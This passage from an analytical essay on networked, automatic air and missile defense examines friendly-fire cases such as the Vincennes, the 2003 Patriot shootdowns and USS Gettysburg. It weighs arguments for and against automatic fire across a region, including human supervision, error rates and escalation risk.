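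Most of the detailed negotiation has taken place in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. That list closely resembles the ICRC's, but under the "when necessary" wording each government judges whether a regional air defense needs such limits. The experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025 and were due to finish before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol to the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

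## When the shared air picture is wrong

Limiting a network's fire to certain places and times only partly protects friendly aircraft, because a person or a machine must still tell friend from enemy within those limits. A track can give an aircraft's position to within a few metres and still have the wrong identity attached.

More radar measurements can make a track's position more accurate, but its identity depends on a few clues, such as an IFF reply or a flight plan, which software or a person has to match to the right track. If a friendly jet's transponder is broken, a hundred more measurements would make the jet easier to hit without identifying it as friendly, since a cruise missile could fly at the same speed and height.

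### How a network mislabels an aircraft

Misaligned radars can make one aircraft appear as two. If a ship's heading reference is off by 5 milliradians, about 0.3 degrees, the ship reports an aircraft 100 kilometres away about 500 metres from its true position. Software that treats reports more than 300 metres apart as separate objects then creates a duplicate track. The aircraft's IFF reply attaches to one track, and the other looks like an unidentified aircraft flying beside it. Raising the limit to a kilometre removes the duplicate, but it could also merge a friendly jet with a missile 800 metres behind it, and the missile would then be labelled friendly.

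When two aircraft cross paths, the software may assign the next echoes to the wrong tracks. Both tracks stay smooth and accurate, but each now has the other's label. Track numbers, which crews use to refer to objects over the radio, can cause a similar mix-up. If a number passes to another aircraft, an operator who looks it up expecting the first one gets accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

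IFF replies can mislead operators when they are stale or not matched to the right track. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a 20-second-old reply appears 5 kilometres behind it on the display. An operator on USS *Vincennes* made a related mistake in 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF equipment kept monitoring the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. He may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground and mistaken it for the airliner's.

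Sometimes an aircraft's identification reply arrives but the software never attaches it to a track. On the screen, that aircraft can look the same as one that hasn't answered. Losing a data link has a similar effect. Friendly aircraft on Link 16 broadcast their position and identity. If the link drops, a ship's radar can still follow them, but the ship stops receiving those messages.

Several units can check one another's work only if they fail independently. If each of three ships has a separate one-in-100 chance of mislabeling a friendly jet, all three will be wrong about the same jet once in a million cases. That can rise to once in 100 if they all run the same faulty program, yet their agreement will look just as convincing.

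An enemy can try to cause these errors by making an attacker look friendly or filling the picture with false objects. The network may then pass the false report to every unit, so its appearance on a second unit's display confirms it only if that unit has its own evidence.

### One track number, two aircraft

The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down received two track numbers within about a minute, and the first was soon reassigned to another aircraft. Investigators reconstructed the sequence largely from the cruiser's data tapes.

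| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The *Vincennes* detects the airliner and reports it to other ships as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS *Sides* reports the same aircraft as 4131, and the computer on the *Vincennes* adopts that number and drops 4474 |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS *Manchester* joins the link and uses 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft at least 100 miles away |
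| 06:52 | An operator on the *Vincennes* calls up 4474 for five seconds |
| 06:54 | The *Vincennes* fires two missiles at 4131 |

The link worked as intended when it settled on a single number for the airliner. Three minutes later, the discarded number, 4474, was assigned to a different aircraft. This was dangerous because an operator who remembered the airliner as 4474 could now look up that number and read the other aircraft's speed and height.

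It isn't clear that this happened. The investigators concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. But someone could still have used an old number. Two people on the *Vincennes* later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 to 450 knots. The airliner's recorded speed was about 380 knots, while the aircraft that had become 4474 was flying at 448. The match may be a coincidence, because the operator who called up 4474 was not one of the two who remembered that speed. The number change shows how sharing tracks can mislead a crew, but it isn't a proven cause of the shootdown.

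People reported that the airliner was descending, although the automation correctly showed it climbing. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

### A Patriot battery without the wider picture

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes, all related to identification.

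The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it heading straight for the battery. Programmers had based the classification criteria on many such missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft didn't answer the coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit.

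The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defense and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry also confirms that the battery lacked the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had proper voice and data links. This may explain why they hadn't received the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that with a better picture, they would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder.

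The network contributed to this accident mainly because it was absent. The automation applied a bad rule to an accurate track, and the soldiers accepted the result.

### The order that fired a launcher

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they kept the launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off since the 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the war.

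Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's radar detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

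Here the link between headquarters and the batteries delivered the order correctly, but the director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Commanders on a network therefore need to see what each weapon will do when its status changes, as well as what the radars have detected. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director hadn't stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the evidence looked clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

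The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the board also found serious weaknesses that contributed to the accidents.

The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes shared and matched their tracks much less well than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". A third weakness was the "largely automatic" operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the crews engaged.

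With 41,000 flights and about 60 batteries, there were up to 2.5 million chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a one-in-a-million error rate would then produce two or three dangerous mistakes. The true number was smaller because no battery could see every flight, but the board was still right that very rare failures become likely in such heavy traffic.

### Why supervising is hard

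In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The periods of boredom may have been much longer than a day, since nine missile engagements shared among 60 batteries over 30 days average one per battery every 200 days.

Hawley's answer draws on decades of research showing that people who supervise machines are poor at watching for rare failures. They also lose practice because they do less of the work themselves, and when something goes wrong they need time to understand the situation before they can act. A Patriot crew may have to notice the failure, work out what is happening and respond within a minute.

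Supervisors also tend to accept the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Army's training made this worse. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied.

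Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded and ambiguous airspace, but its automatic mode gave crews few chances to correct it and few options between letting an engagement run and stopping it. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If so, the difference between consent and veto depends on the crew's skill as well as on the switch setting.

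Hawley thinks automation is clearly necessary against a large missile attack, when a crew that distrusts the computer too much could fall behind. He recommends that crews use difficult cases to learn when the system deserves trust, and that engineers test designs with real operators early enough to change them.

Much of this comes from one expert, Hawley, describing his own experience, but he had described the main problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, before the accidents. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army has since added more oversight of engagements and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

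### The unknown drone at Tower 22

A defense can also fail by not firing. On January 28, 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a remote US outpost in Jordan. Officials said the next day that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. Later preliminary findings, carried by UAS Vision, suggested instead that the drone had flown too low for the base to detect.

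The Army's investigation, as described by Stars and Stripes (2025), gives a different account. Shortly after 4 a.m., staff at the base learned that a channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. At 5:30 the night crew was watching an American drone come in to land. A minute later, the screen showed an alert for an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and their camera were still following the American drone, and at 5:35 there was a low whirring sound.

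The warning had reached the base, and the automated system had detected the drone and correctly shown it as unknown, but the people on watch were looking at something else. Another radar on the network would have added little, because the alert was already on the screen about four minutes before the drone arrived.

An automatic defense might have reacted without waiting for the crew. According to the earlier findings, Tower 22 had only electronic defenses against drones, and an automatic jammer might also have brought down the American drone as it landed. Losing an uncrewed aircraft would have been much less serious than losing three lives, but the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft matters much more when it has people aboard.

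### The *Gettysburg* and the missing friendly reply

Parts of USS *Gettysburg*'s network weren't working when the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18F jets late on December 21, 2024, Greenwich time. The jets were returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members in the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile missed another jet by about 100 feet (30 metres), according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

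The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Link 16 had worked badly for weeks. Marine Corps Times reported that it failed for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shots. Investigators also found a problem with the Link 16 messages that aircraft use to report their own position.

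The ship's IFF was no more dependable. Crew members told investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the system had several intermittent faults. Some replies were stale, others didn't appear, and the IFF data sometimes failed to correlate with CEC's shared tracks. The people on watch during the shootdown didn't know that IFF wasn't working properly.

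Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The E-2D plane overhead had a radar fault. The cruiser reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the watch was changing. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens labelled "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The crew also knew less about the flying plan than they should have. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

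Automation thus gave the captain an incomplete picture, but it was he who decided to fire. The investigators concluded that he had enough information overall to know he shouldn't. They also found that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical explanation in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before a launch, Eyer wrote, the ship automatically sends a coded IFF challenge and blocks the shot if the target answers correctly. He said that one operator received a friendly reply earlier in the evening and another recognized the jet from its radar signals, but that the ship's software sometimes held up both kinds of message, along with the aircraft's reports of their own position. If that is right, the friendly reply didn't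 reach the automatic safeguard, which failed for the same reason the people did.

Eyer, writing before the Navy released its findings, said that CEC was down and that a working CEC would have eliminated the chance of the accident. That claim needs particular caution because the investigators described a different fault, saying that IFF failed to correlate with CEC. A CEC that was running but not receiving the right IFF data could have given the crew an excellent track of an apparently unidentified jet.

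The strike group was also slow to stop the shooting. At 11:25 p.m., its legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the strike group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the second launch. But the ship had also targeted a third jet, though it never fired at that one, and the delay was dangerous because a veto from another ship offers little protection if it takes five minutes to use.

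Other ships had the IFF fault too. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem was "across the board", and by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A second Aegis ship with the same fault could have lost the same friendly replies, so a report from it that the jets were unidentified might have added no real evidence.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis software. The criticism of the crew is fair, but better training alone wouldn't have repaired a fault on other ships.

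### Missing links and faulty links

The Tornado's loss is a good argument for connecting units, because the battery lacked information that others had. A second radar might also have shown that the missile track was false before the F/A-18 accident. But the *Gettysburg* was already connected, and its crew relied on links and identification equipment that were failing without their knowledge.

An undetected fault can be worse than an obvious gap because it changes what a missing IFF reply means. Suppose 100 friendly jets and 10 missiles approach a ship during a campaign. When IFF works, 98 of the jets give a friendly reply and no missile does. The second column shows the effect of a fault that loses half of the replies.

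| | IFF working | Half of the replies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jets with no reply on the screen | 2 | 51 |
| Missiles with no reply on the screen | 10 | 10 |
| Share of silent objects that are missiles | 83 percent | 16 percent |

A crew that doesn't know about the fault will think a silent object is very probably a missile, when it is much more likely to be a friendly jet. A preset rule that requires "no valid friendly reply" has the same weakness and will select about 25 times as many friendly jets as its designers expected.

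Engineers can reduce the danger by making the network monitor its own equipment and suspend automatic fire when an important source fails. This works well for a complete loss of contact, which is easy to detect. Intermittent faults like those on the *Gettysburg* are harder to detect because some replies still arrive and the system looks healthy. To catch them, the ship could check whether friendly aircraft whose positions it already knows are answering as often as they should.

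People still need to understand the links in a network as more are added. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had more sources of information than the Patriot battery in Kuwait, but they also had to keep track of the condition of more sources during an attack.

### Why these cases give no error rate

We can't estimate from these accidents how often automatic fire on a network would hit a friendly aircraft, partly because so few of them involved automatic fire. People ordered the shots at the Iranian airliner and the *Gettysburg*'s targets, and the British inquiry attributes the Tornado's loss to a launch by the crew. Nobody fired at the drone at Tower 22. The F/A-18 accident is the only one in which a launcher clearly fired without anyone intending that shot, and that happened after a misunderstood human order.

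An automatic rule would not necessarily make the same mistakes as a human crew. A rule that used the *Vincennes* computer's data might have spared the airliner, because the computer showed it climbing. But the computer's data contributed to the mistake on the *Gettysburg*, so an automatic rule there might have fired at the same jets, or at more of them.

The rate also depends on what it is measured against. Patriot crews in Iraq carried out 11 engagements, by Hawley's count, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made, those two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. The first figure bears on how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second on the danger to an ordinary flight. Calculating a rate for automatic fire would also require knowing how many hours the batteries spent in automatic mode and how many friendly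 aircraft came within reach during those hours.

Even with the right count of flights, one accident would be weak evidence. If accidents happen independently, one accident in a given period is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 per period. To show with the same confidence that a system wrongly fires at fewer than one friendly flight in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 flights without a mistake. At the pace of the 2003 campaign, that would take seven months if every flight passed within reach of weapons in automatic mode. A software update or a new kind of target could make much of that record irrelevant.

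The known accidents also don't include every failure. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, which a list of shootdowns would leave out. If the *Gettysburg* had fired only the missile that missed, the public might have learned much less about the faults on board.

Early reports can also lead people to misclassify an accident. When three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, which many readers would take to mean missile batteries on the ground. Later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, it may have fired three missiles while responding to aerial activity, though officials hadn't publicly confirmed that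 account when Ryan wrote. Anyone who counted the three losses as failures of a ground-based network in the first days was probably wrong.

Hawley describes a similar limit in his own field. Researchers can predict quite well what kinds of mistakes people and automated systems will make together, but not how many they will make or when.

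## Does the case for automatic self-defense extend to a whole theater?

With no reliable error rate to go on, anyone who wants a network to fire automatically across a region has to reason from the automatic weapons that militaries already accept. That argument has three premises:

1. Automatic self-defense is acceptable because human approval would come too late, the targets are munitions, people supervise the weapon, and its errors stay contained.
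2. Networked defense keeps these four features.
3. What matters is whether a defense has these features, however many platforms share the work.

If all three claims are true, automatic fire across a whole theater is acceptable too. The claim about the number of platforms is easy to accept, since a crew is in the same danger whether its own radar or a neighbor's finds the missile. It is harder to say whether a network keeps the four features, and whether those features alone made automatic self-defense acceptable.

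### The cost of waiting for approval

Supporters can point out that a network often tracks targets better than a lone ship or battery and wastes fewer interceptors. They can add that people can die because of the wait for approval. In the earlier example of 40 threats in four minutes, requiring consent for every shot left an average of 15.6 missiles that nobody fired at. Suppose an interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time and each missile that gets through kills five people. The delay then causes about 62 additional deaths.

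Under veto, the system fires at those missiles too, but it has a 40 percent chance of firing at the one friendly aircraft among the tracks. If that aircraft has a crew of two, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.64 lives. A commander who insisted on approving every shot would protect two aviators by sacrificing nearly a hundred times as many people on the ground.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a similar case on a podcast in early 2026, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He also described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He thought automatic fire would carry little risk in that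 case "because it's in space". The laser is ordinary local defense, but in the missile example he applies the same reasoning to weapons that may be thousands of kilometres from the people they protect.

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, goes further in *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), a discussion transcript from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defense. She expects a major power to attack with many missiles over a wide area, so many sensors would have to guide many interceptors at once. She thinks this would leave no time for people to approve or even supervise shots, and that only "fully autonomous command and control" could keep up.

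### More warning, larger raids

Ships are allowed to fire automatically because their crews don't have time to approve each shot, so a network that detects missiles minutes earlier weakens that justification. Supporters of automatic defense across a theater can answer that an attacker will send more missiles until there is again too little time to approve each shot.

Both points are right, and which one applies depends on the size of the raid. With three minutes of warning and 10 seconds per track, two operators can examine 36 tracks, which is enough for a raid of 12 missiles but not for one of 80. Lack of time can therefore justify automatic fire during a raid too large for the crew, but not a standing permission that also applies when the crew has only one doubtful track to examine.

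Porter supports her broader claim with a calculation about one interceptor and one hypersonic missile. Less than about seven seconds can pass between the interceptor's last radio update and the moment its own sensor finds the target. This is a good reason to automate the end of the flight, which interceptors have long handled by themselves. But those seven seconds come after launch, so they don't show that there was too little time for a person to approve the launch.

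Her point about numbers is more persuasive. She criticizes planners for assuming that an enemy will launch only one or two missiles and that operators will have 20 minutes for each. A defense that works only under those conditions would fail in the kind of war it is meant for.

### Aircraft with people aboard

Whether the targets can be assumed to be munitions depends on what else is flying within reach. Militaries first gave weapons autonomy in targeting against objects at sea and in the air, which are generally simpler settings than land, according to *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) by Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The sky within two kilometres of a warship is usually simple, but the sky over a whole region contains airliners, which can reverse the calculation about delay. If the friendly aircraft among the 40 tracks carries 200 people instead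 of two, the expected loss under veto rises to 64 lives, slightly more than the veto saves.

An airliner at cruising height rarely looks like a missile, so the real risk should be much smaller, but it isn't negligible. Air defenses shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and Bode and Watts examine both cases in *Meaning-less Human Control*.

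Supporters could propose limiting automatic fire to objects that can only be missiles, such as those descending steeply from space. This would restore the premise for ballistic missiles but do little for the cruise missiles and drones that a regional defense also has to stop, because these can fly at the same speeds and heights as aircraft.

### A supervisor far from both ends

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian scholars from a group that works for arms control of robotic weapons, offer some support for the first premise. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) distinguishes five levels of control. At the highest, a person selects every target and starts every attack. At the lowest, a program does both after activation without further human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the second-lowest level, at which a person can veto an attack, might be enough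 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German base-defense gun MANTIS.

Bode and Watts reject the premise even for these weapons. They argue that decades of automatic air defense have moved operators from active control to passive supervision and made that reduced role seem normal. In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and can question its choices as well as stop it.

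A Phalanx operator has a fair chance of meeting the first two conditions, because the gun uses simple tests and covers only a small area around the ship. A supervisor on a large network may be far from both the launcher and the target, and may see only data that software has already combined. Porter's design would not preserve even that view. She says no command center will be able to follow everything in real time, and that engineers should format the data for machines whether or not a person can understand it. She may be right about what the fastest defense would require, but she can't also rely on the precedent of supervised weapons, because her network would have no supervisors.

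Other planners want to keep people involved. At a missile defense symposium, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described using AI to respond faster while moving people from active control to supervision, Defense One (2025) reported. The launchers themselves may have nobody nearby, though. Major General Frank Lozano, the Army's program executive officer for missiles and space, told Defense News (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025) that launchers now have crews of at least two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, the Army might put missiles in containers or in the ground and check on them only every couple of weeks.

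A distant supervisor with good information may be better than a nearby one without it, as long as the connection works. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was beside its radar, while the people who knew more about the friendly aircraft were elsewhere.

Porter expects an enemy to jam that connection. If it fails, approval can't reach the launcher even when there are minutes left, which is an argument for letting the launcher fire by itself. But an order to stop can't reach it either, so a launcher that keeps firing is then at the lowest of Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control.

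### One fault, many launchers

Suppose 20 batteries each have a one-in-1,000 chance, in a given month, of developing a software fault that makes them fire at friendly aircraft. If the faults are independent, the chance that three or more batteries have one in the same month is about one in 900,000. If all 20 run the same software, so that any fault affects all of them, the chance that all 20 have one is one in 1,000. The average number of faulty batteries is 0.02 in both cases, so comparing average error rates would not show the difference.

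A network makes some problems easier to fix. Engineers can correct the shared software once, and one order to stop can reach every battery. But someone has to notice the problem and give the order in time, and the strike group around the *Gettysburg* took almost five minutes to do that.

Designers can also limit the damage in advance by requiring a person to renew each battery's permission after it fires two interceptors automatically. If each battery holds 32 interceptors, this would reduce the number that the shared fault could release from 640 to 40 before anyone renews permission. The limit would also apply during a real attack, so officers would need to renew permission quickly.

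Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to keep any single contractor from owning the software that connects Golden Dome's sensors to its weapons, because one owner would create a single point of failure. Open interfaces would let different companies supply different parts. Using several suppliers helps against a flaw in one company's program, but less against a false track that every program receives.

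### Whom to leave undefended

A regional network short of interceptors has to choose which places to leave undefended, a choice that a ship protecting only itself doesn't face. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect interceptors in orbit to leave some missiles to defenses farther along the flight path, but those defenses may have no interceptors to spare.

This objection is to the first premise. The list is incomplete because a network might keep all four features and still do something that automatic self-defense never did.

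One can reply that people still face the choice if they turn the automation off. Without a network, only the towns that happen to lie near a battery get protection. Human commanders under pressure might also favor a place they know, or fire at the first missile they see. Officials who set the priorities beforehand can at least consult others and explain their reasons. This is a good reply, but it justifies automatic assignment by the authority of the people who set the priorities, and a ship's captain doesn't get that authority from the right to self-defense.

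### Five cases, from a ship to another country's sky

These considerations carry different weight at different distances. The table shows which of the four features survive in five invented cases.

| Case | Too little time to approve | Target is a munition | People can supervise | Errors stay contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship defends itself using another ship's track | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
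| A ship defends its neighbor | Usually | Less certain | Mostly | Mostly |
| A battery defends one town and leaves another | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| A network fires at a crewed bomber before it launches | Rarely | No | Yes, if the links work | No |
| An interceptor destroys a rising missile over the launching state | Yes | Uncertain | Barely | No |

Suppose a headland hides an incoming missile from a destroyer's radar, but a frigate farther out tracks the missile, and the destroyer fires automatically on the frigate's data. The case for automatic self-defense still holds, because the destroyer's crew are the people in danger, they have only seconds to respond, and they can switch the weapon off. However, they can't check the target against their own radar, and a fault on the frigate can mislead them. The captain could reasonably accept these risks by requiring a fresh track and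 strong evidence that the object is a missile heading for the ship. Relying on the ship's own sensor is a useful safeguard, but self-defense doesn't depend on it.

Now suppose the missile is heading for the frigate, and the destroyer fires to protect it. A ship's captain usually knows when its own helicopter or drone is due back, but the captain of a neighboring ship may not. An object flying low toward the frigate is therefore weaker evidence of an attack when the destroyer's software classifies it. This begins to weaken the premise that the network keeps the four features, because the target is less certain to be a munition. The two ships can largely fix this by sharing their flight schedules and agreeing which of them fires, so the precedent still extends across a few kilometres of open sea.

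In the third case, a battery with one interceptor left faces two rockets, one heading for a town of 20,000 people and the other for a town of 8,000. This case matches ordinary point defense on every feature in the table. The rockets are munitions, the crew is on duty, and a mistaken shot would do limited damage. But the four features are not enough to make automatic fire acceptable, because they give no basis for choosing which town to save.

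One official might always protect the larger town. Another might think the smaller town deserves some chance and set the software to choose at random, protecting the smaller town in two cases out of seven. Either rule is defensible, but people in both towns can fairly ask who chose it. If an accountable official did, the automatic shot may still be acceptable, but it relies on a justification that a lone ship defending itself doesn't need.

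### Bombers and rising missiles

Suppose a bomber carries eight cruise missiles and has to fly another 200 kilometres before it can launch them. At 250 metres per second, that takes more than 13 minutes. Destroying the bomber before it launches might take one interceptor instead of eight or more, so a wartime air defense commander would have a strong reason to fire early.

Three of the four features are missing here, so the premise that a network preserves them is wrong. There is usually time to ask a person, the target has a crew, and the consequences of a mistake could spread far beyond the aircraft. General Mike Murray said, when he led Army Futures Command, that a person must take part in the decision whenever the effect is lethal to another human being. He thought this was within existing policy, but CSIS points out that no such rule existed, and US policy would count the bomber as equipment.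 In a 2006 briefing published by NDIA, an American defense industry association, Navy engineer John Canning proposed a similar division under the slogan "let men target men". His rule is easier to apply to an infantryman than to a bomber, which is a machine with people inside.

The bomber also hasn't attacked yet. Riki Ellison, who founded the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance and hosted Porter's talk, said that defensive and offensive fire can no longer be told apart. If he is right, automatic fire can't be justified as defense, because the same permission might also allow a strike that starts the fighting.

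A self-defense shot adds little to the risk of escalation because the enemy has already fired and the interceptor usually kills nobody. Shooting down a bomber is riskier because the bomber may not be attacking. Air forces sometimes fly near a rival's airspace to test its reactions and then turn back. If a network killed the crew of such an aircraft, both governments would have to deal with the deaths before they knew whether anyone had intended the shot, and the bomber's government would be under pressure to retaliate.

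The argument from time applies again when the target is a missile that is still rising. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) puts the time to decide and intercept at about three minutes for a defense that destroys missiles while their motors are still burning. It adds that AI would at least have to identify the launch correctly. The AI might also have to determine whether the object is a weapon, a test missile or a space rocket.

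Even if the system correctly identifies a weapon, it can't determine with certainty where the weapon is going. For a missile meant to fly 10,000 kilometres and accelerating at 5 g near the end of its burn, each further second adds about 50 metres per second to its speed and roughly 300 kilometres to its range. If the motor stopped ten seconds early, the missile would come down about 2,400 kilometres short. An interceptor has to strike before the burn ends, when the missile might still be aimed at any of several countries, so calling the strike self-defense is partly a guess.

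The same numbers also weaken the argument that the effects are contained. If the interceptor wrecks the motor but leaves the warhead intact, it keeps flying and may land in a country that had no part in the war. Michael says the risk is low "because it's in space," but an interceptor that starts in space can still have consequences on the ground.

The other government may also see the interception as the beginning of an attack. If the object was a satellite launcher, a foreign weapon has destroyed the country's rocket over its own territory. If it was a missile test during a crisis, the country's leaders may fear that the United States is trying to disarm them. Porter also wants the United States to be able to disrupt an enemy's command systems at any time, and an interception during a communications failure would look even more like a first strike. Leaders who feared one might launch their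 remaining missiles while they still could.

Mistakes of this kind can happen even without interceptors. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames and reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A Soviet defense that fired automatically on the same data would have sent interceptors toward the United States.

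Suppose other countries carry out 100 space launches and missile tests a year, and the system mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken interception is about 10 percent. A defense that fires automatically only during a confirmed war would face far fewer of these launches, but someone would have to confirm the war very quickly.

Porter, who supports Golden Dome, argues that a major power won't attack unless it is nearly certain of success, so a defense that creates doubt makes war less likely. That may well be true of a planned attack, but it doesn't apply to a war that starts because software misread a launch. The same defense could make a planned attack less likely while making an accidental war more likely. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who also support the program, compare its questions about authority to those of nuclear command, which governments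 have settled over 70 years through doctrine and law.

### Proposals between consent and full automation

One compromise is to let software track targets and assign weapons but require a person to approve each shot. Just Security describes a precedent in Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, although operators reportedly still decide whether to attack. Requiring approval suits the bomber because there is time to think and a mistake would kill people. It works poorly against a raid of 80 missiles, and it is useless against a rising missile if the approver is asleep.

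Consent also has to involve a real judgment. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require designers to give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine recommends a target. In the case of the two towns, the system would have to show the operator that its recommendation leaves one of them undefended.

A second proposal would allow automatic fire only in declared zones. A navy might warn aircraft to stay out of a 20-kilometre circle of open sea during an attack, which would make an intruder more suspicious and leave fewer aircraft to hit by mistake. A damaged friendly jet could still enter the zone, so the navy would still need to identify aircraft before firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter. For targets that appear unexpectedly in a well-understood setting, they would still require human approval of each attack and confirmation that no civilians are present.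 For the defense of occupied sites and vehicles, they would require only a human veto. That exception might cover the zone around a ship but not one that spans a region.

Commanders could instead limit automatic fire to objects that two sensors both identify as missiles. Suppose a heat-sensing satellite and a radar each recognize 95 percent of attacking missiles and each mistake one harmless object in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will mistake only one harmless object in a million for a missile. Both will recognize about 90 percent of real missiles, so in a raid of 40, people would have to examine about four, which one operator could do in 40 seconds. This looks like the best of the compromises for ballistic missiles, although the errors might not be independent if one program processed the data from both sensors.

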